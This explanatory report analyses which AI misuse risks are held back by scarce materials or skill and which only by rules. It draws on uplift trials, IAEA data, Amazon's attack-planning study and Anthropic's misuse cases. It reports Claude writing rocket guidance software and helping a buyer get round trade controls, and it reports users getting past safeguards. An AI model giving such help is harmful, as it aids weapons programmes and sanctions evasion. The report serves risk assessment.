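# Which AI risks are limited by built-in resource barriers and which only by rules

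## What is a built-in barrier, and how does it differ from a rule?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, answer technical questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without supervision. The same abilities can help people do harm, but most harmful projects also need things that an AI system cannot simply provide. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction. A fraudulent email needs an internet connection and a willing sender. The law, the policies of email and AI companies, and ordinary decency keep most people from sending one.

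Judging which AI risks are growing requires knowing what currently limits each harm. A barrier based on scarce resources can weaken as technology gets cheaper, without anyone deciding to remove it. A rule can lapse in a day if a company changes its policy or a government stops enforcing a law, but people can also write a new one.

### Terms and a sorting test

A harm pathway is the chain of steps from someone's intention, or an AI system's action, to actual damage. A banknote forger, for example, needs equipment, suitable paper, the skill to make a convincing note, and then shops that accept it. The damage occurs when a shopkeeper is left with worthless paper. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events that leads from one hazard to a concrete harm, past barriers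 that may hold or fail.

A built-in barrier is a limit that would remain if everyone ignored every law and company policy. Scarce material, skill, computing power and labour can all be built-in barriers. For example, a forger needs an engraver's skill, and much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by practice or from each other.

A rule is a limit that works only because people make, follow or enforce it. The law against counterfeiting is a rule, and so are company policies, professional customs and a shopkeeper's habit of holding large banknotes up to the light.

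A mixed barrier is a rule that works because a physical bottleneck makes it enforceable. Few mills can make banknote paper, so a government that wants to control the supply has only those mills to watch. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998) observed in *The Laws of Cyberspace* that laws against selling pornography to children work tolerably well in shops because a child can hardly hide being a child. On the internet of 1995 anyone could hide their age, so the same laws had no practical point of enforcement. He added that network designers could create one, as Harvard did when it let only registered machines connect, unlike the University of Chicago.

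One can tell a built-in barrier from a rule by asking what would still stop an attempt if everyone ignored every law and policy tomorrow. The forger would still lack the engraver's skill, which is a built-in barrier, but the shopkeeper's caution, which depends on rules, would be gone. The word "tomorrow" matters because some scarcity results from past rules. A guarded store of dangerous material would still be hard to reach on the first morning, but much easier after a year without guards.

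The safeguards AI developers use to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans, count as rules because they exist only as long as the developer chooses to run them. They are software, and a user who meets a refusal may experience it as a built-in barrier. Lessig grouped software with physical architecture. *Regulation by Software* (2005), a reply to him, treats it as a separate kind of constraint, neither law nor architecture, partly because software can fail suddenly. The case for calling safeguards rules is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer no longer controls how people use them.

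### Four kinds of constraint

Lessig's full scheme has four parts, which he illustrates with smoking in *Code v2* (2006). The law forbids sales to minors, social norms make people ask before smoking in someone else's car, the market sets a price, and the cigarette's design, such as its smell, limits where people can smoke it. Design is part of what Lessig calls architecture, meaning the world as a person finds it, whether nature or other people made it that way.

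Built-in barriers differ from laws and norms in that they work without anyone enforcing them, a property Lessig calls "self-executing". A speed bump slows drivers even when no police officer is there to enforce the speed limit. Built-in barriers can also act earlier, as a lock obstructs a burglar before he gets in, while the law acts only afterwards, if at all. The lock works even if the burglar doesn't know it is there, whereas a law deters only people who have heard of it. These differences matter for misuse because built-in barriers keep working against people who do not fear punishment, the group that worries security planners most.

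Architecture corresponds roughly to built-in barriers, and law and norms to rules. A price can include both. Under the sorting test, the part that reflects scarce labour or material is a built-in barrier, while any part that comes from a tax is a rule. Lessig points out that prices constrain people only when property law is in place. If everyone ignored the law against theft, the forger could take a printing press without paying, but someone would still have had to build it.

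A few architectural constraints, such as the speed of light, are absolute. Most are like a locked door, which a determined person can break down. Scarce skill, labour and computing power can also be overcome, so whether they prevent something depends on who is attempting it and when.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a satellite tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car. Justice Samuel Alito noted that four weeks of traditional surveillance would have required a large team of agents. His wider point, as summarised in Alston Privacy's *Supreme Court Rules that Certain GPS Surveillance Constitutes a Search*, was that before computers, people's main protection against intrusive surveillance was its difficulty and expense. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) calls such protections "latent structural constraints", meaning physical or technological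 barriers that regulate without being law.

A national police force could afford such a team for an important suspect. A criminal group might have managed it once, a company would seldom have found it worth the money, and a lone person could not have done it at all. Cheap trackers made surveillance affordable for all four. The need for a large team therefore limited only some actors in some years, and the same is true of any limit that skill or computing power places on an AI-assisted harm. Rules also constrain some actors less than others, since a state can exempt itself from its own laws and a criminal group can move to a country where nobody will prosecute it.

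### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, divide the path from intention to damage into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. An actor acquires the necessary capabilities, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. The chain covers only deliberate misuse, whereas a harm pathway can also begin with an AI system acting in a way nobody intended.

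Some of the capabilities in the chain are not AI. In 2021, two researchers used drug-discovery software on a 2015 laptop to list more than 40,000 predicted toxins in a few hours. Poisoning anyone would still require obtaining ingredients, making a substance and distributing it. Anderljung and Hazell point out that much of the export control regime for chemical weapons restricts the chemicals rather than the information. Similarly, AI can write propaganda posts, but a large online campaign also needs accounts that look authentic.

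Rules can apply at every stage. Developers can leave harmful material out of training data or limit who uses a model, and sellers of computing power can check their customers. After misuse has happened, platforms can label content or slow its spread. Later, courts can punish the perpetrator and legislators can change the law. Built-in barriers sit mostly in the capabilities stage, which is also the stage where Anderljung and Hazell consider rules least precise, because a developer seldom knows what a user will do with an answer. For example, a question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone paid to defend it.

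A restriction meant to stop misuse can also block legitimate use. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff compares the harm a restriction prevents with the benefit it destroys, by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use. As an invented example, if a model has one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 1% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 90. The product is 9, so the filter prevents nine units of harm for every unit of benefit it destroys. If it blocked 30% of legitimate uses instead, the product would be 0.3, and the filter would do more harm than good.

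Built-in barriers also obstruct legitimate users, but nobody chose to impose them. When such a barrier erodes, somebody has to decide whether to replace it with a rule that would also obstruct those users. Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting capabilities where measures at later stages are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a well-targeted restriction is available.

### A toy calculation

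One barrier can matter much more than another, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people try to forge banknotes. Half of them obtain the equipment, which leaves 500. Of those, 2% have or acquire the skill, which leaves 10. Of those, 10% get suitable paper, which leaves one, and 30% of people who get that far manage to spend the notes. The expected number of successes is therefore 0.3, meaning that if this happened ten times, about three forgers would succeed in total.

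| Situation | Equipment | Skill | Paper | Spending | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Everyone has equipment | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A copier does most of the skilled work | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The same copier, but no paper anywhere | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Giving everyone free equipment only doubles the expected number of successes, while a copier that raises the skill share from 0.02 to 0.2 multiplies it by ten. If the attempts are independent, that tenfold increase raises the chance of at least one success from about 26% to about 95%.

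Skill is the binding barrier at the start, meaning the step that currently stops most attempts, so that easing other steps changes little. It stops 98% of the people who reach it, and this share, rather than the number of people stopped, determines which barrier is binding. The equipment step stops more people, 500 compared with 490, but only because it comes earlier. Once the copier arrives, paper becomes the binding barrier. If paper is unobtainable, the copier makes no difference.

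"Changes little" is a matter of degree. In the starting situation, unlimited paper would also multiply the result by ten. The other steps become unimportant only as the chance of passing the binding step approaches zero. If only one person in 100,000 could pass the skill step, 1,000 attempts would yield 0.01 expected successes even if every other step were certain to succeed.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a related exercise called bottleneck analysis. Assessors raise one aspect of an AI system as far as is realistic, hold the others constant, and look for the level at which new pathways to harm become possible.

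In real chains, the steps depend on one another, so multiplying their probabilities can mislead. Touzet and colleagues count this dependence among the main difficulties of estimating AI risk. Attackers, for instance, learn from failed attempts. Someone with a rare skill may also know where to find rare materials, in which case multiplying shares taken from separate groups of people will understate how many get through the whole chain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the success probability for one kind of computer attack. Multiplying the estimates for each phase gave 0.084, while evidence on the chain as a whole gave 0.60, about seven times as much. The report leaves the discrepancy as an open question. A calculation like the forger's is useful for finding the binding barrier, but it is a poor way to forecast how many attacks will succeed.

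### Evidence that a barrier is eroding

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other tools they already have, usually the internet. But according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model.

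The most direct measure of uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a control group without it, give both the same task, and compare an outcome they chose in advance, such as the share who finish. Because the groups are alike on average, a large difference probably comes from the AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of one such trial in February 2026. The researchers divided 153 people without training in the field between an AI group and an internet-only group, and followed them through eight weeks of basic laboratory work in molecular biology. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

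Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in ten. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is one in twenty, so this result is not significant. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from −2 to 22 points, so AI might not help at all, or it might more than double the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval of about 6 to 14 points.

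"No significant effect" is a weaker finding than "no effect", particularly in small trials. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about their uplift studies and found a median sample of 110 people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of one in 200 for new causal claims, and more attention to the size of effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the single yes-or-no test as a goal, and favours measuring success at many points along a task and recording how people use the AI.

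Even a large trial answers a narrow question. Several of the problems that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues would tend to hide uplift:

- People in the control group may use AI anyway. In a drug trial they probably could not get hold of the drug.
- Participants who have never used AI may gain little from it, and the same people might do much better after six months of practice.
- A study covers one pathway, and no uplift there does not rule out uplift on another.

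It is not obvious which way other problems bias the results. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and patience differ. Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how they perform. Some designs address part of this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, in which the organisers tried to give each experimental group a similar mix of prior experience with AI. They invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

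Tests of AI alone are far quicker. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers can rerun on every new model. For years, a poor score was good evidence that a knowledge barrier still held. According to METR, models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests no longer provide that evidence. A high score also does not by itself show that a novice could use the knowledge. Touzet and colleagues say more generally that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. Tests of AI alone are more directly relevant to harms that happen entirely on a computer, where the model may not need a person to carry out any steps, provided the test environment resembles a real one.

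Price trends show when poorer actors can afford an input. In 2023, 750 words of text from an OpenAI model cost $0.002 (Anderljung and Hazell), which almost eliminated the cost of writing as a limit on mass-produced deception. But a price reflects the difficulty of only one step, and forgers who lacked skill gained little from cheap equipment.

Records of misuse are the only evidence that real people have completed a whole pathway, but they arrive late and omit any misuse that nobody noticed. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they were written. An absence of records is even harder to interpret, because a barrier may have stopped people or nobody may have tried.

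All this evidence goes out of date, and trials do so fastest. Four new frontier models appeared while METR's researcher was running the laboratory trial. AI help is also shifting from chatbots, which answer questions and leave the work to the user, to agents, which carry out many steps themselves with software tools. A trial of how well a chatbot coaches a novice may therefore measure a step that the novice no longer has to take. Users also become more practised, and AI spreads into the ordinary tools that the control group uses. These changes do not always increase the danger. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the study was still being designed.

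METR proposes large trials about twice a year to check the benchmark tests that developers run on each new model between trials. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly. They cannot do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

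## Which weapons still depend on scarce materials?

Every weapon requires physical objects, but some of these objects are much harder to get than others. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", exposes people to radiation without a nuclear explosion. It needs a strong radioactive source of the kind that hospitals and factories use. A chemical weapon needs precursors, the ingredients of a toxic substance. Conventional weapons, such as guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones, need manufactured parts and explosives.

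| Weapon | What an actor must obtain | Kind of barrier | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Built-in for anyone who has to produce it, mixed for a thief | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), national regulators |
| Radiological | A strong radioactive source | Mixed: sources are in everyday use, under licence | National regulators; the IAEA collects reports of losses |
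| Chemical | Precursors | Mixed: many have ordinary industrial uses, under treaty and export controls | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), export authorities |
| Conventional | Parts, explosives and a workshop or factory | Mixed, and low for states and armed groups that already have suppliers | Export authorities, United Nations panels |

### Fissile material

The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, describes highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the "fissile materials needed to make a nuclear weapon". Producing either is an industrial project. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share takes an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and extracting it takes a reprocessing plant. A lone attacker or a small group would not have the resources to build and run such plants, even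 if no law stopped them. AI might help engineers design a plant, but they would still have to build and run it.

Someone trying to steal weapons-usable nuclear material faces a different barrier, the rules that require guards, inventories and staff vetting. These rules work fairly well because the material is in so few places. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that ranks countries on nuclear security, lists 22 countries with at least a kilogram of it.

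The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database gives some idea of how well controls on nuclear material work. It lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which radioactive material was outside regulatory control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 359 of these were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Only 14% of the 4,626 incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved only grams. The last seizure of kilograms was in 1994.

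This record is incomplete because nobody knows how many illicit sales succeeded and states report incidents voluntarily. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) notes that only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any incidents in 2025. Reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of older incidents. Inspectors also depend on what governments disclose. In August 2026, the IAEA's director said the agency had gained access to nuclear material at an undisclosed site in Syria after the government told it about the site, according to Reuters' *Nuclear material found in Syria will remain in the country, minister says* (2026).

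The rules that protect fissile material are also weakening, for reasons unrelated to AI. The latest Nuclear Security Index (NTI, 2026) reports that nuclear security has deteriorated sharply in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material. Both have suspended international cooperation, and Russia is producing more of the material. The US score fell more than any country's has between editions of the index, mainly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear sites, lost some of its independence. Several countries are increasing their stocks of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, although the global stock of highly enriched uranium is slowly shrinking. Forty-seven countries have not ratified the amended treaty on protecting nuclear material.

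### Radioactive sources and chemical precursors

Radioactive sources are far more widespread. The IAEA estimates that nuclear and other radioactive material is shipped about 20 million times a year for medicine, industry, farming, energy and education, although many shipments contain too little radiation to injure a crowd. Its database records 730 thefts and attempted thefts since 1993. Almost 55% of them happened during authorised transport, rising to nearly 70% in the past decade. In more than 59% of the transport thefts, nobody has recovered the material, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

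Very few of these losses led to an attack. BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) reported that, of the cases the IAEA grouped as trafficking or malicious use, it classed fewer than 2% as malicious use, or at most about seven in three decades. Almost 86% were trafficking for profit, and the rest were scams and frauds. Thieves often take a device for its resale or scrap value and may not care that it is radioactive.

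The small number of attacks is weak evidence that licensing stops attackers, since few of the known thieves seem to have wanted a weapon. Some traffickers also appear to be more capable. In 2024 the IAEA said no well-organised case had occurred for almost a decade, but its 2026 fact sheet mentions a few better-resourced cases during the past ten years. Late reporting might explain the difference.

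Access to radioactive sources is limited partly by the material itself and partly by rules, because regulators can inspect licensed holders such as hospitals and haulage firms. But these rules are often weaker than they look, because most governments that have pledged to secure their sources have not put the pledge into national law, according to NTI, which recommends making these commitments legally binding.

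Chemical precursors are harder still to restrict, because many are ordinary industrial goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. It also lists chemicals of particular concern, which member states must declare. The OPCW checks the declarations and inspects plants, while national authorities license exports. Without these controls, anyone with enough money could buy many of the ingredients, but they would still need equipment and chemical skill.

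Past plots suggest that obtaining some harmful chemical is feasible but causing mass casualties is much harder. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* draws on a database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals. Of 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release something, 214 led to use, and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 42 radiological plots, three led to use, and none caused that many casualties. The comparison is rough because the database omits vague schemes and people who gave up before they had a plot, who may include many would-be nuclear attackers put off by the scarcity of material.

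### Planning an attack with AI

The same paper reports one of the largest tests of whether AI helps people plan such attacks. Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a firm whose researchers study these weapons, published the paper in July 2026. The test used a pre-release version of the model. The paper refers to 527 red teams, meaning people who play the attacker in an exercise, but elsewhere calls them 527 participants.

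Most participants had a little relevant training. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. Amazon excluded people with no training from these three domains because it judged that they could not act on a model's instructions, so the study provides little evidence about them there. For nuclear weapons, participants needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

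Each participant planned an attack on behalf of an invented character. In three of the domains, the character had $7,500 and aimed to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear character had $75,000 and aimed only to acquire fissile material and smuggle it across a border, so those plans did not include building or using a weapon.

The organisers divided participants into three groups:

- The crossover group planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine. On a second day its members spent four hours revising their plans with the AI model.
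- The control-only group planned for one day with a search engine.
- The treatment-only group planned for one day with the model.

The researchers measured uplift in two ways. They compared plans that people wrote with the model from the start against all the first-day plans written without it, and they compared the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones. No group spent a second day revising without AI, so some of the improvement in the second comparison may have come from the four extra hours of work.

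Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether AI had contributed. Technical experts judged the science, while operational experts, with backgrounds in terrorism research, policing, intelligence or the military, judged the practical side. They scored accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated the chance of success as a percentage. If two graders differed widely, another expert joined them. In all, 67 experts took part.

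To count as "material uplift" in the study, an improvement had to meet two conditions. It had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of comparisons, since some differences will appear by chance when there are many. It also had to equal at least a tenth of the scale, or 10 percentage points on an estimate of success. At least one measure had to meet both conditions in both comparisons, so extra revision time alone could not produce a positive result.

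Only the radiological domain met the threshold. The table shows the experts' average estimates for AI-assisted plans beside the study's benchmarks from past cases. Where the technical and operational experts disagreed, the study used the lower average.

| Domain | Material uplift | Chance of delivering the weapon | Benchmark | Chance of 100 or more casualties | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
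| Chemical | No | 11% | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 26% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 7% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | No | 8% (acquiring and smuggling material) | 17% | Not part of the task | None |

The nuclear benchmark is based on 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of high-risk material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of those cases. No past biological or radiological plot caused as many as 100 casualties, so the study based its benchmarks for those weapons on smaller attacks.

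The percentages in the table rate the AI-assisted plans themselves, not how much the AI improved them. They also depend on who was grading. For delivery of a biological weapon, the technical experts' average was 7% and the operational experts' was 25%.

The casualty estimates look too high. The technical experts gave chemical plans an 11% chance of delivery and also an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that nearly every delivered attack would cause mass casualties. In the record of past plots, only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks did so, about 5%. Many of those attackers may have had smaller aims, but the gap is large enough to make the casualty estimates less reliable than the delivery estimates.

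Experts rated 69% of the model's chemical instruction that they reviewed as expert-level or better, compared with 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological. Yet chemical plans showed no technical uplift, although revising them with AI improved some practical aspects. Good scientific instruction adds little if a search engine already provides enough of it, or if the main difficulty is something instruction doesn't address. It is still unclear why the radiological plans improved, and the paper makes finding out a high priority.

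Amazon then trained the model further on examples of the harmful help and updated its content filter. In a retest with the same method, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, though the paper gives no figures. These changes strengthened a rule without affecting the supply of radioactive sources or the controls on them.

The study measures only planning. Participants wrote down how they would obtain materials, but nobody carried out a plan, so they never had to find a seller, pass a licence check or handle anything dangerous. When grading a single stage, the experts assumed that all earlier stages had succeeded, so someone who would never have obtained the material could still score well on a later stage. Only the estimates for whole plans took every step into account. Even the nuclear result shows only that the acquisition plans did not impress the experts.

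### Conventional weapons

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases in which people used the company's AI model, Claude, in conventional weapons programmes. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved weapons software or design, and two involved procurement or intelligence.

The Yemeni case came closest to an actual weapon. A team in the north of the country used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The team test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon. Anthropic does not name the group, but Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, concludes from the context that it was the Houthis,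 the Iran-backed militia.

In Russia, a small freelance team built software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. A user in China drafted a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a proposal of more than 200 pages. Another user in China worked through 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on air defences, and its default scenario came to include 12 targets in Taiwan. A third user in China collected public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.

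Anthropic reports that the users in the four design cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. AI took over software engineering and paperwork, but the users still had to make and test the weapons. AI could reduce the skilled labour these users needed, and materials were not their main obstacle. The cases cannot show whether someone without a workshop, parts or explosives would have made any progress.

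These cases are also an incomplete sample, because Anthropic could study only activity it detected on its own service. Its safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni team's requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The Chinese user working on air defences ran another model on an internal network, where an account ban has no effect.

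### Can AI make materials easier to get?

The case that AI leaves material barriers untouched is strongest for fissile material. Software cannot enrich uranium, and no ordinary commercial product can replace fissile material. Amazon's nuclear task covered acquisition and smuggling, the steps where AI might have helped a small group, and Amazon found no significant uplift. Most known traffickers have been poorly equipped opportunists, according to the IAEA, so there is little sign of an organised market that a better-informed buyer could use.

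The best counterevidence is Anthropic's second Russian case. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In briefings to his director, he openly described the effort as a way around European trade controls. Claude helped him find suppliers and draft letters and tender documents. Together with other software, it automated work that a procurement clerk would normally do.

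AI reduced the labour needed to get round trade controls, which work partly because getting round them is slow and tedious, but it did not make the goods any less scarce. This buyer was working for government and defence customers and already had a budget, so the case is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do. Anthropic also does not show how much he obtained only because of AI. The company says such activity is particularly hard to prevent because each request, such as asking for a price, looks routine.

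AI could also weaken the protection of existing stocks of nuclear material. Nuclear sites use computers to track material, run cameras and alarms, and control access, according to *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (NTI, 2026). Only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require yearly cybersecurity assessments, which NTI calls the bare minimum now that AI-powered attacks are becoming more sophisticated. Its example of such an attack involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it cites no AI-assisted theft of nuclear material.

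Insiders such as employees, contractors or guards have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas require staff to report suspicious behaviour. In 2014 someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium, shutting down a reactor and causing about €30 million in damage. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but did not find enough evidence to charge anyone. The scarcity of nuclear material does not limit this kind of sabotage, because the attacker does not have to remove any from the plant.

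Replacing a controlled material with an uncontrolled one is mainly a concern for chemical weapons. In 2021, drug-discovery software proposed more than 40,000 predicted toxins, much faster than governments can add chemicals to a control list. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans unlisted chemicals if someone intends to use them as weapons. Someone would also have to make the molecule and confirm that it behaves as predicted.

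AI can matter for radiological weapons without affecting access to materials, because the materials are already within reach. This was the only domain in which Amazon's model improved the plans enough to count as material uplift. Losses of radioactive sources during transport are common, and many government pledges in this area lack legal force. Retraining one model removes only that model's help, while better control of the sources would also obstruct attackers who use an open-weight model or no AI at all.

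## Is expert knowledge still a barrier to biological misuse?

Biological weapons don't require enriched uranium, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) names specialised expertise and tacit knowledge as one of the most important historical barriers to making them. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Some of that expertise is useful for desk work, meaning answering technical questions and writing plans, while the rest matters only in a laboratory. AI has made the clearest difference to the desk work.

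### The first trials

Two trials from 2024 found that access to an AI model had no clear effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people play attackers and write plans, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans were about equally good, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The plans written with AI had major flaws.

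In OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

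These results are weak evidence about current models. RAND's participants used public versions of the AI, and refusals hindered them, so the trial partly tested a rule. OpenAI avoided this problem by using a version with fewer restrictions. Both trials were small enough to miss a moderate effect, and the models they tested were far weaker than today's.

AI has improved quickly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. Anthropic found that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them, even though the experts answered questions within their own specialities. Experts average 22%, which looks low partly because an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement from a list. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

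### Novices answering expert questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use this knowledge. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tests. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several frontier models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

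Novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without it, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers for each wrong one. Despite this large gain, novices with AI still got most of the questions wrong.

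They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparison scores |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average for AI alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, best AI alone 49.2% |
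| LAB-Bench (biology research questions) | 42.2% | Best AI alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | Best AI alone 21.1% |
| Long-Form Virology (a design task) | 53.4% | Novices without AI 58.2% |

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The short-answer results also come from only ten people, none with a science background, who each answered many questions over two months. The other 47 participants had studied science or engineering and mostly did one long task each.

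AI produced no measurable gain on the task in the last row of the table, where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may therefore have come from helping participants find the right information. The evidence from this task is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

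On most of the tests, the best AI model working alone did better than novices who had AI, so the novices were evidently not using AI as well as they could have. Most tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher.

The trial therefore understates how much the same models could help more practised users. The novices also appear to have added little knowledge of their own. For questions of this kind, access to a good model matters more than training in biology.

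On Humanity's Last Exam, people working with AI seem to have done better than either would alone. But a few participants found some of the questions online, which may have inflated their scores. The researchers also stopped collecting data for that test early.

Safeguards did not obviously slow the novices down. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them, though some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a legitimate biology student might ask, so the figure does not show how the models would respond to someone openly planning an attack.

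### Trained biologists writing plans

A person can miss many questions on a test and still score well, but a single mistake can make a laboratory plan fail. Amazon's trial graded whole attack plans and found no material uplift for biology among people with a little training. The best evidence on trained biologists comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safeguards when they release it.

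For its card on Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. Graders checked each protocol at 18 critical points, where a single error would make the whole procedure fail. The AI version tested lacked the usual safeguards, so refusals should not have hidden its abilities.

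| Group | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than six other biologists who had only the internet. According to a secondary account, the two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.37 of the maximum score. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical failures. The AI alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so a doctorate added little on this written task.

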